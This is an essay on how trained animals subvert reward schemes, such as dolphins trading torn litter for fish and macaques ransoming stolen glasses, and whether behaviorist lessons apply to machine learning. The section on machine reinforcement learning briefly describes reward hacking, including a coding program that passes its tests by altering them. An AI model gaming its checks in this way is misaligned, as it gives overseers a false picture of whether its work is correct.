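# How trained animals defeat reward schemes, what behaviorists learned from it, and whether the lessons apply to machine learning

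## Reinforcement, and three ways a training arrangement can go wrong

Animal trainers and experimental psychologists change an animal's behavior mainly by changing what follows it. A dolphin gets a fish for jumping, or a rat gets a pellet for pressing a lever, and the animal does it more often. Psychologists call this operant conditioning. It works on a very wide range of species, but trainers have recorded its failures for decades. Some animals collect the food without doing the job. Others lose the food because an inborn habit takes over, and others pick up the right answer from the posture of the person holding the reward. Engineers who train computer programs with numerical rewards have also seen programs collect the reward without doing the job.

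Much of the vocabulary comes from B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist who studied rats and pigeons in small automated boxes from the 1930s onward. Keller and Marian Breland worked in his laboratory at the University of Minnesota. They also joined a wartime project to teach pigeons to guide bombs, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *Keller Breland (1915–1965)*. In the 1940s they founded Animal Behavior Enterprises, which the Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Marian Breland Bailey (1920–2001)* describes as the first science-based animal training company.

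### A rat, a lever and food

The plainest example is Skinner's own, described in *A Brief Survey of Operant Behavior* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). A hungry rat spends several days in a box where an automatic dispenser occasionally drops a bit of food into a tray. The rat soon goes to the tray whenever it hears the dispenser. Then the experimenter slightly raises a small lever on the wall, so that a touch pushes it down, closing an electric circuit that sets off the dispenser. Sooner or later the rat touches the lever and eats, and that one delivery of food is enough to make it start pressing fairly rapidly.

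The food is a reinforcer, meaning something that makes the behavior it follows more frequent. Because reinforcers are defined by their effect, the same thing can be a reinforcer for one animal and not for another. *It Takes More Than Fish* (Kuczaj and Xitco, 2002), a review of marine mammal training, describes an experiment by the psychologist David Premack in which rats had to lick a drinking tube before a running wheel would turn. Thirsty rats licked and did not run. Rats that were not thirsty licked, ran until the wheel stopped, and licked again, so for them running was the reinforcer.

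The contingency is the rule that actually links behavior to reward. In the rat's box, the wiring sets this rule. Pressing the lever closes a circuit that delivers food, whether the rat uses its paw or its nose.

After a press, the rat hears the dispenser before it gets the food. Skinner counted that sound as the effective reinforcer, because days of pairing with food had made it one. Trainers arrange the same thing on purpose. A dolphin at the top of a jump is too far away to feed, so the trainer blows a whistle at that moment and feeds it afterward at the poolside. The whistle is a bridge, a signal that marks the correct act and fills the gap before the food arrives.

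A rat will bump into a lever unaided, but a pigeon is unlikely to bowl without training. In shaping, the trainer rewards successive approximations to the desired behavior and raises the standard at each step. Peterson, in *The World's First Look at Shaping*, dates the first shaping by hand to 1943, when Skinner and two students, one of them Keller Breland, taught a pigeon to swat a wooden ball down a miniature alley on the top floor of a Minneapolis flour mill.

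In 1952 *LOOK* magazine published a bolder demonstration. A reporter had brought Skinner a young Dalmatian called Agnes and asked him to train her to run up a wall. Skinner first paired the flash of the photographer's strobe with cubes of beef so that the flash could serve as the bridge. He then taped horizontal stripes to the wall and rewarded Agnes for getting her head above one stripe, then a higher one. It took twenty minutes. Skinner had put up the stripes to help himself judge height, but the photographs led Peterson to think that they also guided Agnes, who seemed to be jumping at them. Peterson also attributes the success partly to luck, since Dalmatians jump readily.

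Once an animal responds reliably, the experimenter need not reward every response. Skinner discovered this when he ran short of food pellets, which he made by hand. In his 1955 address *A Case History in Scientific Method*, he recalled working out one Saturday that the supply would be gone by Monday morning and deciding to reward only one press a minute. The pellets lasted, and each rat settled into pressing at a fairly constant rate.

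A schedule is the rule that determines which responses earn the reward. Ratio schedules depend on the number of responses and interval schedules on elapsed time, and either can be fixed or variable. Skinner described the resulting patterns in *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior* (American Scientist, 1957). On a fixed interval of ten minutes, a pigeon almost stops pecking after each feeding and speeds up as the next one approaches. If the interval varies at random, the bird pecks at a steady rate. Fixed ratios, which Skinner compared to piece-rate pay, produce long, fast runs with a pause after each reward. Gambling machines use variable ratios, which keep activity very high for little reward.

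When the reward stops, the behavior declines, a process called extinction. Skinner recorded his first extinction curve by accident, when the food magazine jammed. The decline can be slow. One pigeon that had gradually reached 900 pecks per feeding made another 73,000 pecks in the first four and a half hours after the experimenters disconnected the food.

The remaining term is the discriminative stimulus, a signal that a certain behavior will now earn a reward. If pressing earns a reward only while a light is on, the rat comes to press in the light and seldom in the dark. The light makes a press more likely but does not force one the way a puff of air forces a blink. In one of Skinner's experiments, a single pigeon pecked at three quite different rhythms depending on whether the key was red, green or yellow, because each color had its own reward schedule. In a dolphin show, the discriminative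 stimulus is usually a trainer's gesture or a tone.

In Pavlovian learning, named after the Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov, a signal predicts food whatever the animal does. If a bell regularly rings before food arrives, a dog will come to salivate at the bell. Pavlovian and operant learning are harder to separate in practice than in theory. As Lewon and Domjan (2026) point out in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, every operant procedure contains a stimulus, a response and an outcome, in that order, so the stimulus and the outcome always occur together and the animal can learn that pairing as well. For example, a rat that presses a lever for food sees the lever shortly before each meal, so it can also learn that the lever predicts food.

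### What the trainer wanted and what the arrangement pays for

The intended behavior is what the trainer wants the animal to do, and the contingency is what actually triggers the reward, whether a switch or a person detects it. In a good arrangement the two coincide, but nothing guarantees this. Skinner's pigeons are a mild example. When experimenters rewarded only very fast pecking, the birds reached 10 or 15 responses a second, and their pecks shrank until the head and beak hardly moved. These pecks still closed the key, so the training failed only if the experimenter wanted full pecks rather than just switch closures.

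Exploitation is unintended behavior that satisfies the contingency and earns reward. The often-told story of Kelly, a dolphin in Mississippi that traded litter for fish, may be an example. A smaller possible example comes from experiments in the 1930s in which chimpanzees worked for tokens they could exchange for food. Kuczaj and Xitco report that when chimpanzees with tokens lived together, they begged for tokens and stole them, and a stolen token bought as much food as an earned one.

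In instinctive drift, an animal gradually replaces a learned act with one typical of its species, even when this delays or loses the reward. The term comes from *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), whose examples include pigs that rooted at coins and raccoons that rubbed them when they were supposed to deposit them in a container.

Handler cueing occurs when a person unintentionally signals which response will earn the reward, and so becomes a discriminative stimulus for the animal. Trainers are prone to this. Kuczaj and Xitco observe that gestures seem particularly salient to marine mammals, and one explanation they offer is that the animal already watches the trainer as the source of both information and reward.

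### Telling exploitation from drift

Exploitation and drift can look alike to a trainer, who sees the wrong act in either case. The trainer can tell them apart by comparing the reward the animal gets with what it would have got by doing the intended behavior. An exploiting animal gets more reward, or the same reward for less effort, while a drifting animal loses reward, or at least gets it later. Breland and Breland based their case on this comparison. Most of their misbehaving animals worked harder than necessary and delayed food they could have had at once.

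An animal that loses reward is not necessarily drifting, since a rat that has eaten its fill also stops pressing the lever and forgoes food. In drift, the act that takes over must be one the species performs anyway, and in the Brelands' cases it had to do with getting food. Hunger helps tell the two apart, because it should bring a sated animal back to work, whereas the Brelands found that more hunger made the drifting worse.

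The test also leaves some cases unclear. The Brelands wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but over half the birds began scratching at it. One chicken might make more than 10,000 unnecessary scratches in a day's performance. The scratching took effort but didn't lose the birds any food, so it gained them too little to count as exploitation and lost them too little to be a clear case of drift. The Brelands themselves considered it the doubtful example on their list.

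Two invented examples show the difference between exploitation and drift. Suppose a parrot is meant to pull a bell cord, and a device releases a seed whenever its microphone picks up the sound of the bell. The parrot learns to whistle the note instead, which is exploitation because it gets the same seeds for less work. Now suppose a terrier gets a biscuit for carrying a cloth toy across a yard to a basket. It does this briskly for a month, then begins to stop halfway and shake the toy, for longer each week. This is drift, because the terrier is following its instinct to shake what it catches, even though it now gets fewer biscuits.

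A pony might be trained to touch whichever of two cards shows more dots. It is nearly always right when its owner stands by, but right only half the time when the person standing by cannot see the cards, because it has been following the owner's lean toward the correct card. This is called handler cueing. Testing the pony with a handler who does not know the answer exposes it, but comparing the rewards it earns would not, because with its owner there the pony touches the correct card and earns its carrot.

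A scent dog's behavior can fit two of the definitions at once. The dog is supposed to sniff along a row of tins and sit at the one that holds a drug sample. The handler knows which tin that is and slows down near it. The dog stops sniffing and sits where the handler slows. This is handler cueing, because a person's unintended signal determines the response. It is also exploitation, because the dog satisfies the contingency by sitting at the right tin without the work of the intended search by smell. The overlap is not a problem, since exploitation concerns what the contingency rewards and cueing concerns where the animal gets its information. Exploitation and drift do exclude each other, at least for one act at one time, because the act cannot leave the animal both better off and worse off.

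An animal subverts, or defeats, a reward scheme when it gets the reward without producing the wanted behavior. The term doesn't imply intention. Skinner denied that the rat's first touch of the lever was an attempt at anything, and the same account also fits the parrot, which happened to whistle, got a seed, and whistled more. Some animals may well do something cleverer, but showing that takes separate evidence. In the 1955 address, Skinner quoted an experimenter from his novel *Walden Two* who used to rage at animals that spoiled a prediction: "Eventually I realized that the subjects were always right."

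### Reinforcement learning in machines

Reinforcement learning in computing takes its name and basic scheme from this psychology. The learner is a program, and its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. A reward function scores its behavior during training, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more probable. For a board game, the reward function can be as simple as a point for a win. Nobody can write such a formula for a good answer to an open question, so chatbot developers use learning from human feedback. People compare or rate sample answers, and commonly a second program that has learned to predict those judgments supplies the scores. In both settings, the reward function corresponds to the contingency and is distinct from what the designers wanted. Reward hacking occurs when a trained program scores well on its reward function without doing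 what its designers wanted. One example, which would be classed as exploitation in an animal, is a coding program that is rewarded for passing tests and passes them by altering the tests.

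## Animals that collect the reward without doing what was wanted

Visitors to Marine Life Oceanarium in Gulfport, Mississippi, kept dropping batteries, cameras, pacifiers and other things into the dolphin pool, so the staff trained the dolphins to bring litter to a trainer in exchange for fish. *Kelly, the Sassy Dolphin* (Eveleth, 2018) describes how one dolphin, Kelly, responded to this arrangement. Eveleth's source is Tim Hoffland, who became the oceanarium's director of training in 1991 and worked with Kelly for about fifteen years.

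The trainers gave the same amount of fish for any piece of litter, large or small. When Kelly found something and no trainer was around to reward her, she hid it under a rock, and she later handed over small pieces whenever a trainer came by. The staff became suspicious because the other dolphins looked around the pool for litter, while Kelly often went straight to the bottom, "like she knew exactly where they were," Hoffland said. They found out why when they drained the pool to replace some of the glass and saw a pile of garbage under the rocks.

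This is one trainer's recollection, given more than ten years after he last saw Kelly. The pile is good evidence that litter had collected there, and a dolphin that swims directly to it is probably using it. But Hoffland doesn't describe anyone seeing Kelly put litter under the rock, and sinking litter may lodge under rocks by itself. A dolphin that had merely found the spot would also have gone straight to the bottom. Popular versions of the story add that Kelly tore up paper to get more fish, but Eveleth mentions small pieces, not tearing.

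An assistant at Marine World in Redwood City, California, saw a dolphin tear up litter and trade the pieces for fish. Futility Closet's *Tursiops Economicus* (2022) quotes the story as the trainer Jim Mullen told it to the psychologist Diana Reiss, who published it in a 2011 book. Mullen gave the dolphins fish for each piece of litter they brought him at the end of the day. One day in the summer of 1978, a dolphin named Spock kept bringing pieces of brown paper, so Mullen sent the assistant below to look through the pool windows. The assistant saw Spock tear a piece off a paper bag stuck behind an inlet pipe, deliver it for a fish and go back for more. On the second trip the assistant saw, the whole bag came out, and Spock pushed it back behind the pipe before tearing off another small piece. This is a better case of exploitation than Kelly's because the assistant watched it happen, but it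 is also a single recollection, published more than thirty years later.

People also say that Kelly baited gulls with fish. That story goes back to a 2003 newspaper article and does not appear in Eveleth's article, so it deserves less weight than the litter story. *Can Dolphins Plan their Behavior?* (Kuczaj, Xitco and Gory, 2010) does describe gull baiting by captive killer whales, which are close relatives of Kelly's species. They lure gulls with bits of fish and then play with the birds they catch. All the whales studied had first watched another whale do it. Some then succeeded quickly, and others needed a long period of trial and error.

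### What a torn sheet is worth

The weakness in Mullen's scheme, and in Hoffland's, is easy to put into numbers. Suppose a trainer pays one fish per piece and a dolphin finds a single sheet of paper. Delivered whole, the sheet earns one fish, and torn into *n* pieces it earns *n*. The dolphin also has costs. Let *c* be the effort of delivering a piece and *t* the effort of making a tear, both measured in fish. Since *n* pieces take *n* − 1 tears, the dolphin's net gain is

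*n*(1 − *c*) − (*n* − 1)*t*.

Each additional piece therefore adds 1 − *c* − *t*. If delivering a piece and tearing one off each take effort worth a tenth of a fish, the whole sheet is worth a net 0.9 fish and ten scraps are worth 8.1. The twentieth tear adds as much as the first, so a dolphin has no reason to stop until the scraps become too small to tear or the trainer objects.

A dolphin that tears up a sheet gets several rewards for it, though the sheet still leaves the pool. A hoarded sheet may earn only the usual reward, but it stays in the water until the dolphin chooses to deliver it. Fixing one problem can leave the other unsolved.

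Rewarding by weight removes the incentive to tear litter into pieces, because the scraps together earn the same amount of fish as the whole sheet, and every tear and extra trip is wasted effort. In practice, fish come in whole units, and a trainer who gives at least one fish for anything, however small, restores the incentive to tear off small scraps. Rewarding by weight also gives the least for a battery or a pacifier, which the staff may want out of the pool more urgently than a large paper bag. It doesn't prevent hoarding, because a sheet kept under a rock can still earn the same reward later. It also makes large objects attractive whether or not they are litter, so an animal has a reason to take a visitor's hat.

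The trainer might instead feed the dolphins at closing time if the pool is clean. Tearing up litter would then gain them nothing, but hiding it would gain them a lot. The trainer would in practice be rewarding a pool that looks clean, and pushing a flip-flop under a rock is less work than carrying it to a trainer. Unless the staff drained the pool every evening, they would be rewarding the hiding they wanted to stop. The fish would also arrive hours after most of the work, too late to show the dolphins which act was right. If several dolphins shared the pool, all of them would eat even if only one had cleaned.

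Rewarding pieces at random discourages tearing only within a limited range of probabilities. If each piece earns a fish with probability *p*, an extra scrap adds *p* − *c* − *t* on average. With the values of *c* and *t* above, delivering a whole sheet is worthwhile when *p* is more than 0.1, and tearing is worthwhile only when *p* is more than 0.2. The scheme works between those values, but the trainer can't know where the range lies, and it shrinks as the dolphin gets better at tearing. Above the range, tearing still multiplies the expected number of fish. The calculation also depends on the dolphin responding to averages. Skinner's variable-ratio schedules kept animals working very fast for little reward, which suggests that a dolphin might keep bringing scraps well after it stopped being worthwhile.

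The extra fish may not have mattered much to Kelly. Most marine mammals in captivity get their full daily ration regardless of how they perform, according to Kuczaj and Xitco. If Marine Life followed this practice, her scheme may have changed when and how she got her fish more than how much she ate.

### Planning, or a history of reinforcement

Eveleth takes the litter story as a sign that Kelly could plan, could put off a reward, and suspected she should hide what she was doing from the trainers and the other dolphins. Ted Turner disagrees with this way of talking about her. He is vice president of Dolphin Cay, the Bahamas facility that took Kelly in after Hurricane Katrina wrecked Marine Life, and he told Eveleth that Kelly does things because someone or something reinforced them. He was answering questions about her personality, not the litter, but he would presumably explain the litter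 the same way.

Kelly may end up with a hidden store of litter because litter left elsewhere disappears, and she doesn't need to know that the trainers would object. On this account, she carries a piece around when no trainer is there and eventually lets go of it. If she drops it in the open, it drifts off or another dolphin delivers it for a fish. If it lodges under a rock, it is still there when a trainer appears, and she fetches it and gets a fish. This strengthens going to the rock. As the rock becomes associated with food, it may also strengthen leaving litter there.

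Tearing could begin when a dolphin pulls at a stuck bag and a scrap comes off. Even Spock's most impressive move, pushing the bag back, has a simple explanation. A bag wedged behind a pipe is easier to tear than a loose one, and Spock had already earned fish with pieces torn from the wedged bag. Reiss thought that the move "had the ring of deliberate action" but considered it "a tough call" whether to describe it as deliberate deception.

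The delay is a problem for Turner's explanation. Kelly may have left litter under the rock hours before she got a fish for it, and a reward mostly strengthens the behavior that came just before it. The explanation therefore depends on a chain of intermediate steps, each with its own learned value, and nobody observed those steps.

Planning is also plausible in dolphins. Kuczaj and his colleagues tested two male bottlenose dolphins at Epcot in Florida with a device that released a fish once a dolphin had dropped four weights into it. The dolphins had learned this by watching divers, who always carried one weight at a time. When the experimenters moved the weights farther away, both dolphins, tested separately, quickly began carrying several on each trip, which they had never done or seen done. In another test, each dolphin had one weight and three boxes, each holding a fish. Two of the boxes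 let the weight fall out of the bottom for reuse, and the third kept it. Both dolphins soon learned to leave the box that kept the weight for last.

The first test is more persuasive than the second, in which a dolphin could have learned the order of the boxes by losing its weight a few times. The researchers doubted that fish alone motivated the animals. They suspected that the fish mainly signaled to a dolphin that it had solved the puzzle, which would also explain why a dolphin that would be fed anyway might bother with scraps of paper. Still, tests on two dolphins at Epcot can only show what Kelly might have been capable of.

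To distinguish planning from trial and error, Kuczaj and colleagues recommend knowing an animal's full behavioral history and giving it unfamiliar problems. Nobody kept a full history of Kelly's behavior, which could have shown how her store began. If she first dropped litter all over the pool and shifted toward the rock over weeks, Turner's view would look right. If she took her first unrewarded find straight to a hiding place and retrieved it when a trainer arrived, planning would be the better explanation.

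Another good experiment would be to start rewarding the dolphins by the weight of the paper they deliver. The trainers could let a dolphin that had been tearing paper deliver one whole sheet for a large reward. A dolphin that understood the new rule might then stop tearing almost at once, while one with only its reinforcement history to go on would probably stop gradually, as it delivered many scraps for small rewards.

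Neither result would show whether the dolphin was hiding litter from the staff. To test that, a trainer could provide two equally secure places for litter, one in plain view of the staff and one out of sight, and never remove anything from either. A dolphin that wanted to conceal its store should prefer the hidden place, especially when a trainer is watching, while one that had merely learned where litter stays put should use both. Kelly probably used a store and may have planned it, but there is no good reason to believe she meant to deceive the staff.

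### Keys, levers and electrified floors

Laboratory rewards usually depend on a switch, and an experimenter who looks only at its output can misunderstand what the animal is doing. *Forgotten History of Behavior Science (#2)* (2023), from the Association for Behavior Analysis International, retells a case that Pliskoff and Gollub published in 1974. Two hungry pigeons got food for operating a key. One pecked faster and faster, as pigeons do. The other, nicknamed Bonnie in the article, stayed slow. The experimenters gave her extra sessions, changed the schedule and increased the amount of food, but none of it helped much.

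Eventually a member of the team looked into the chamber. Bonnie had never pecked the key. She stood at the back, jumped with her wings fluttering and her head bent to avoid the ceiling, and kicked at the key with one foot, though many of the kicks missed.

Bonnie's kick counts as exploitation, even though pecking would have been easier and would have brought more food per minute. It wasn't drift, because she had no learned peck for the kick to replace. According to ABAI, the kick happened to be rewarded early, worked well enough, and kept her from developing other ways of operating the key. Reinforcement can therefore establish a method far worse than the best one available, and an observer who sees only the efficient tricks may give animals too much credit for cleverness.

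Some experimenters rewarded rats for pressing a lever by ending an electric shock. They wanted one press per shock, but the rats pressed as soon as the shock began and then held the lever down, often until the next shock a minute or so later. *Lever holding behavior during a leverlift shock escape procedure* (Davis, Hirschorn and Hurwitz, 1973) reviews the attempts to explain this. One explanation was that holding prepared the rat for the next shock, since rats already on the lever when a shock started ended it sooner. Another was that a rat simply kept doing whatever it had been doing when the shock stopped.

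The psychologist Robert Bolles suggested instead that many of the recorded lever presses were twitches caused by the shock. Rats that cannot flee tend to freeze, and a rat that has just pressed a lever freezes with its paws on it. When the next shock arrives, the rat lurches or its muscles contract, the lever comes up and goes down again, and the apparatus records an escape.

An obvious remedy was to punish the holding. Migler (1963), in *Experimental self-punishment and superstitious escape behavior*, gave rats a very brief shock for holding the lever, but they kept holding it. Some took several thousand of these punishments in a session, although the shocks they could escape came very infrequently. If Bolles was right, shock was a particularly poor penalty, because shock makes rats freeze. Other experimenters had required the rat to release the lever, and that hadn't stopped the holding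 either.

Davis and his colleagues had six rats end the shock in the usual way, by pressing the lever down, and another six end it by lifting the lever. Both movements required 12 grams of force. Each rat had 15 daily sessions of 50 shocks. In the last five sessions, the pressing rats held the lever for 85.5 percent of the time on average, and the lifting rats for 6.5 percent. The most persistent lifter held it for 15 percent of the session, and the least persistent presser for 79 percent. Both groups ended every shock, in about three-quarters of a second.

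The new design hardly changed what the rats did between shocks. The lifting rats positioned themselves under the lever and pushed it up with their backs when the shock came. Then they froze beneath it without touching it. The redesign had separated freezing from the measurement of lever holding, which showed that the two were different. Davis and his colleagues took the result as support for Bolles, while admitting that crouching under a lever might also be good preparation for lifting it. They counted against the preparation theory an earlier experiment in which rats had to press one lever and then another to end a shock. Those rats held the second lever, although holding the first would have given them a head start.

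Rats needed an average of 90 minutes and 90 shocks to learn to use the lift lever, compared with 30 minutes and 35 shocks for pressing, and only six of the nine rats learned it. Even trained rats sometimes seemed disoriented and thrust their backs upward in the wrong parts of the cage.

Lever holding is exploitation if a rat does it because it shortens the next shock. If the rat is only freezing in a convenient place, the behavior is closer to instinctive drift, except that the rat loses nothing by it. Experimenters guard against lever holding in either case. In *The effects of valproic acid on appetitive and aversive instrumental learning* (2014), rats could avoid a shock altogether by pressing a bar after a warning tone, but any rat that kept the bar down for more than five seconds received continuous shock pulses until it let go.

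Some rats avoided shock by standing on only certain parts of the cage floor. Experimenters commonly delivered shock through metal bars or wires under the rat's feet, and a rat that stood without completing the circuit felt nothing. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, told a story about this from his student days at Harvard, which Web of Stories' *The cleverest rat* recorded in 2011. He said a psychologist had built a cage in which the odd wires carried a positive voltage and the even wires a negative one, so that a rat with four feet on the floor would nearly always touch both. By the next day the rat had learned to step only on the even wires, and it was eating all the food without getting a shock. The experimenters gave up. Minsky called it "just a funny story" and couldn't remember whose experiment it was, so it is weak evidence, but the loophole was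 real. Equipment makers closed it with scramblers, devices that keep changing which bars carry which charge so that no set of bars stays safe. Davis and his colleagues used one, and they also electrified the lever and the rear wall.

Azrin (1967), in *A rat chamber and electrode procedure for avoidance conditioning*, went further by restraining the rat and delivering the shock through electrodes on its skin instead of through the floor. Azrin listed the "elimination of all unauthorized escape or avoidance reactions" as one advantage. The procedure closes the loophole by preventing nearly everything else the rat could do, so it would not help someone train a dolphin to tidy a pool.

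### Food that goes to the wrong animal

Most of these arrangements had one animal in the cage, but when several share it, an animal can also live on another's work. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer filmed this at Yale in the 1930s, in an experiment described by Schultz-Figueroa (2021), a historian of scientific film. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever and eat from a food chute on the same wall. Mowrer then moved the chute to the opposite wall. A rat on its own could still press the lever and run across to eat. But with three rats in the cage, according to a film caption reproduced by Medicine on Screen, "the animal that works most has least chance of securing what he has 'produced'."

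It took the rats four days to settle down. At first they all worked and got nothing, because the food went to whoever was near the chute. Then they all crowded around the chute and fought over the space, and no food came because none of them was pressing. Finally one rat did nearly all the pressing and rushed back each time to grab some of the food from the two waiting there. According to the film's closing captions, other groups of rats arrived at the same solution, and it lasted as long as the apparatus stayed the same.

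The film isn't the best evidence, because it was made to illustrate a theory of social class and Mowrer cut the scenes in which rats jumped out of the open top of the cage, which they did often. A later experiment with more animals had a similar result. Khromova (1995), in *The behavioral phenomenon of "parasitism" in rats*, trained 29 male rats individually in a box with the lever and feeder on opposite walls, then put them together in fixed pairs for 100 sessions. Usually one rat did most of the pressing and its partner ate. Some rats switched from working to waiting during the experiment and others did the reverse, so the roles weren't permanent traits.

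In both experiments, a press by any rat released food, and the apparatus did not distinguish between the rat that pressed and the rat that ate. The waiting rats could therefore eat without pressing the lever. Feeding all the dolphins for a clean pool would have the same fault.

Tokens make it even easier for an animal to collect a reward without doing what was wanted, because the animal can carry them off. *Payday for Primates* (*Natural History*, 1947) is a popular account of John Wolfe's experiments at Yale with six young chimpanzees. The chimpanzees could earn white poker chips by lifting a weighted handle and exchange each chip for a grape at a vending machine. They also learned to ignore brass slugs, which fitted the slot but yielded nothing.

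When Wolfe's team offered a supply of chips to two females living together, Bula took nearly all of them. Bimba whined and held out an empty hand until Bula gave her one. When Bimba was with a male called Velt, he chose his chips first, spent them, and then stared at her until she dropped hers, which he spent too. Velt lost his own chips to another male, Moos, and soon stopped picking up chips when Moos was around.

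The experimenters had handed out these chips. The article describes no chimpanzee taking chips that another had earned, so the episodes show that having a chip mattered regardless of how the chimpanzee got it, but they don't quite show theft replacing work. Another of Wolfe's results makes that plausible. When Moos had no chips, he almost always lifted the handle at least 100 times in ten minutes. When he was given 30 chips beforehand, he lifted it 13 times. A chimpanzee that could take 30 chips from a neighbor might also work less.

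The magazine told all this to amuse its readers, which is not enough to support conclusions about chimpanzees. A later study, *Token transfer between mother and offspring chimpanzees*, supports at least the part about begging. As the young chimpanzees took more of the tokens, they also whimpered and cried more, which made their mothers hold back from taking any. Tokens mostly changed hands after begging, though a mother sometimes let her offspring take one straight from her hand.

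### Ransom at Uluwatu

Wolfe's experiments had inspired another psychologist to study Trader, a capuchin monkey at the San Diego zoo. Trader held out bits of wood, stones or straw to any visitor who came by with peanuts, and if the visitor accepted, he went to find something else to trade. The visitors had no use for these objects, but they gave him peanuts because the exchange amused them.

Long-tailed macaques at the Uluwatu temple in Bali snatch glasses, hats, shoes and phones from visitors, and the temple staff offer them eggs, crackers or small bags of fruit until they give the things back. The staff want to recover the property, but by feeding monkeys that are holding valuable items, they also reward stealing.

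Leca, Gunst and colleagues (2021) filmed the monkeys on 273 days in 2015 and 2016 for *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*. The population numbered 333, and earlier research had found that about half of the identified animals robbed visitors and over a third both robbed and bartered. The researchers measured an object's value by how often its theft led someone to try to barter for its return. The table compares this with how common each kind of object was in a sample of visitors and how often the monkeys took it. The shares are calculated from the researchers' counts.

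| Object | Share of objects within reach | Share of successful thefts | Thefts that led to an attempted exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty containers | 12% | 8% | 8.4% |
| Accessories, such as hairpins | 10% | 8% | 16.3% |
| Hats and scarves | 12% | 7% | 74.3% |
| Shoes | 43% | 25% | 75.8% |
| Glasses | 11% | 50% | 90.6% |
| Electronics and wallets | 12% | 2% | 98.7% |

Glasses made up about a ninth of the items the monkeys could reach but half of those they stole. People were even more likely to offer something in exchange for phones and wallets, yet the monkeys seldom tried to steal them. The monkeys may have chosen glasses because they were easier to grab, since 83 percent of attempts on them succeeded, compared with 62 percent for electronics and wallets. Leca and colleagues found no significant correlation between ease of theft and choice of object, but they compared only six kinds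 of object, so their test could have missed a fairly strong correlation.

Researchers dealt with that problem in an experiment by making both objects equally easy to take. They put a tray in front of 15 monkeys, five from each of three age groups, with a hat or shoe on one side and glasses or a phone on the other. Adults took the more valuable object in 70 of 80 trials and subadults in 68. Juveniles took it in 45, which is close to chance.

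When the older monkeys held a more valuable object, such as glasses or a phone, they also waited for more offers and were more likely to collect several items of food before letting go. Adults holding these objects turned down their least favorite food more often than when they held a hat or shoe. Contrary to prediction, monkeys with valuable objects did not refuse significantly more food before accepting a different kind.

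Older monkeys were better at all of this. Juveniles succeeded in 39 percent of their robberies and adults in 69 percent, and success in bartering rose from 72 to 92 percent. The researchers attribute much of the improvement to trial and error, but note that pulling a flip-flop off an adult's foot also takes strength. They compared monkeys of different ages rather than following the same monkeys as they grew up, so the data cannot separate the effects of practice and growth very well.

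Leca and his colleagues call this economic decision-making. The numbers show, far more securely than any story about Kelly, that older macaques respond to what they can get for an object, but not that the monkeys plan. An adult at Uluwatu has probably exchanged many pairs of glasses and been offered little for hairpins, and that history could produce the same choices. The researchers include associative learning among the abilities involved. It might help to study the time between the robbery and the exchange, which *Cohort dominance rank and "robbing and bartering" among subadult male long-tailed macaques* (2022) treats as a separate phase of the behavior. If a monkey guarded its first pair of stolen glasses and waited near the staff before anyone had ever rewarded it for an exchange, its own history of reward would be unlikely to explain this, though it might have learned from watching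 others.

Animals can also exploit rewards that depend on an item's value. Hoffland's trainers gave the same reward for everything, and Kelly brought small pieces. The temple staff at Uluwatu offer more for items that matter more to visitors, and the monkeys have learned which items those are. Refusing to trade would presumably discourage the robberies in the long run, but a visitor whose phone had been taken might not get it back, and only later visitors would benefit. The exchanges have probably gone on for at least thirty years.

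## Behavior rewarded by accident of timing

The torn paper and the stolen glasses brought food because people accepted them in exchange. A reward can also strengthen an act that has no effect on the food, because the animal did it just before eating. Psychologists call this adventitious, or accidental, reinforcement. Suppose a dog barks, then sits, and gets a biscuit for sitting. Because the bark also came a second or two before the biscuit, the dog may start to bark before every sit. Barking earns the dog nothing that sitting quietly wouldn't, so the dog isn't exploiting the reward scheme.

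### Food every fifteen seconds

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon*, Skinner (1948) fed pigeons regardless of what they did. He kept eight birds at 75 percent of their well-fed weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock swung a food hopper into reach every 15 seconds and held it there for five. Six of the eight birds developed movements so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung the head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements toward the floor.

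Skinner explained this as a feedback loop. A bird happens to be turning when the hopper appears, so it turns more. That makes it more likely to be turning at the next delivery, which strengthens the habit again. The gap between feedings has to be short at first, partly because the bird makes many unrewarded turns during a long gap, and these weaken the habit. Fifteen seconds was much more effective than a minute. Once the habit was established, though, Skinner could extend the gap to two minutes and the habit showed no sign of weakening.

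Skinner's most detailed evidence came from a single bird that he fed once a minute. The bird first moved its head sharply to the left, and over many hours this movement grew into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the food, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before it nearly quit. The hop returned when he resumed feeding. After a second extinction, the bird began walking around the cage instead and never hopped that way again, as one would expect if the hop had first been reinforced by chance.

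Skinner compared the birds to card players with rituals for changing their luck, but he said only that a pigeon behaves "as if" its movements caused the food. Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, tested whether pigeons can tell when their own pecking caused an event. Six birds pecked at a lit key until something happened. Sometimes a peck caused it, and sometimes it happened regardless. The birds then reported which by choosing between two side keys. They were fairly accurate when the event was just the light going off, but close to chance when it was food, perhaps because eating turned them away from the keys. They had no general bias toward reporting that they had caused the food, but they did favor the right-hand key, whichever answer it stood for.

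### What pigeons do between feedings

Skinner mostly watched his birds and described what they did. Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, recorded four pigeons second by second, in some conditions for more than 100 daily sessions. Food again came regardless of what the birds did, either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals averaging 8 seconds. An observer pressed buttons to log 16 kinds of activity, from preening to pecking the wall, so the researchers could calculate how likely each one was in each second after a feeding.

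The behavior settled into two classes. Interim activities filled the early part of the interval, when food was never due. They included turning, flapping the wings and pecking the floor, and they varied widely from bird to bird. The terminal response began later and usually continued until the food arrived. When food came every 12 seconds, this response started 6 to 8 seconds after the previous feeding, and in all four birds it eventually became pecking at the wall that held the food hopper.

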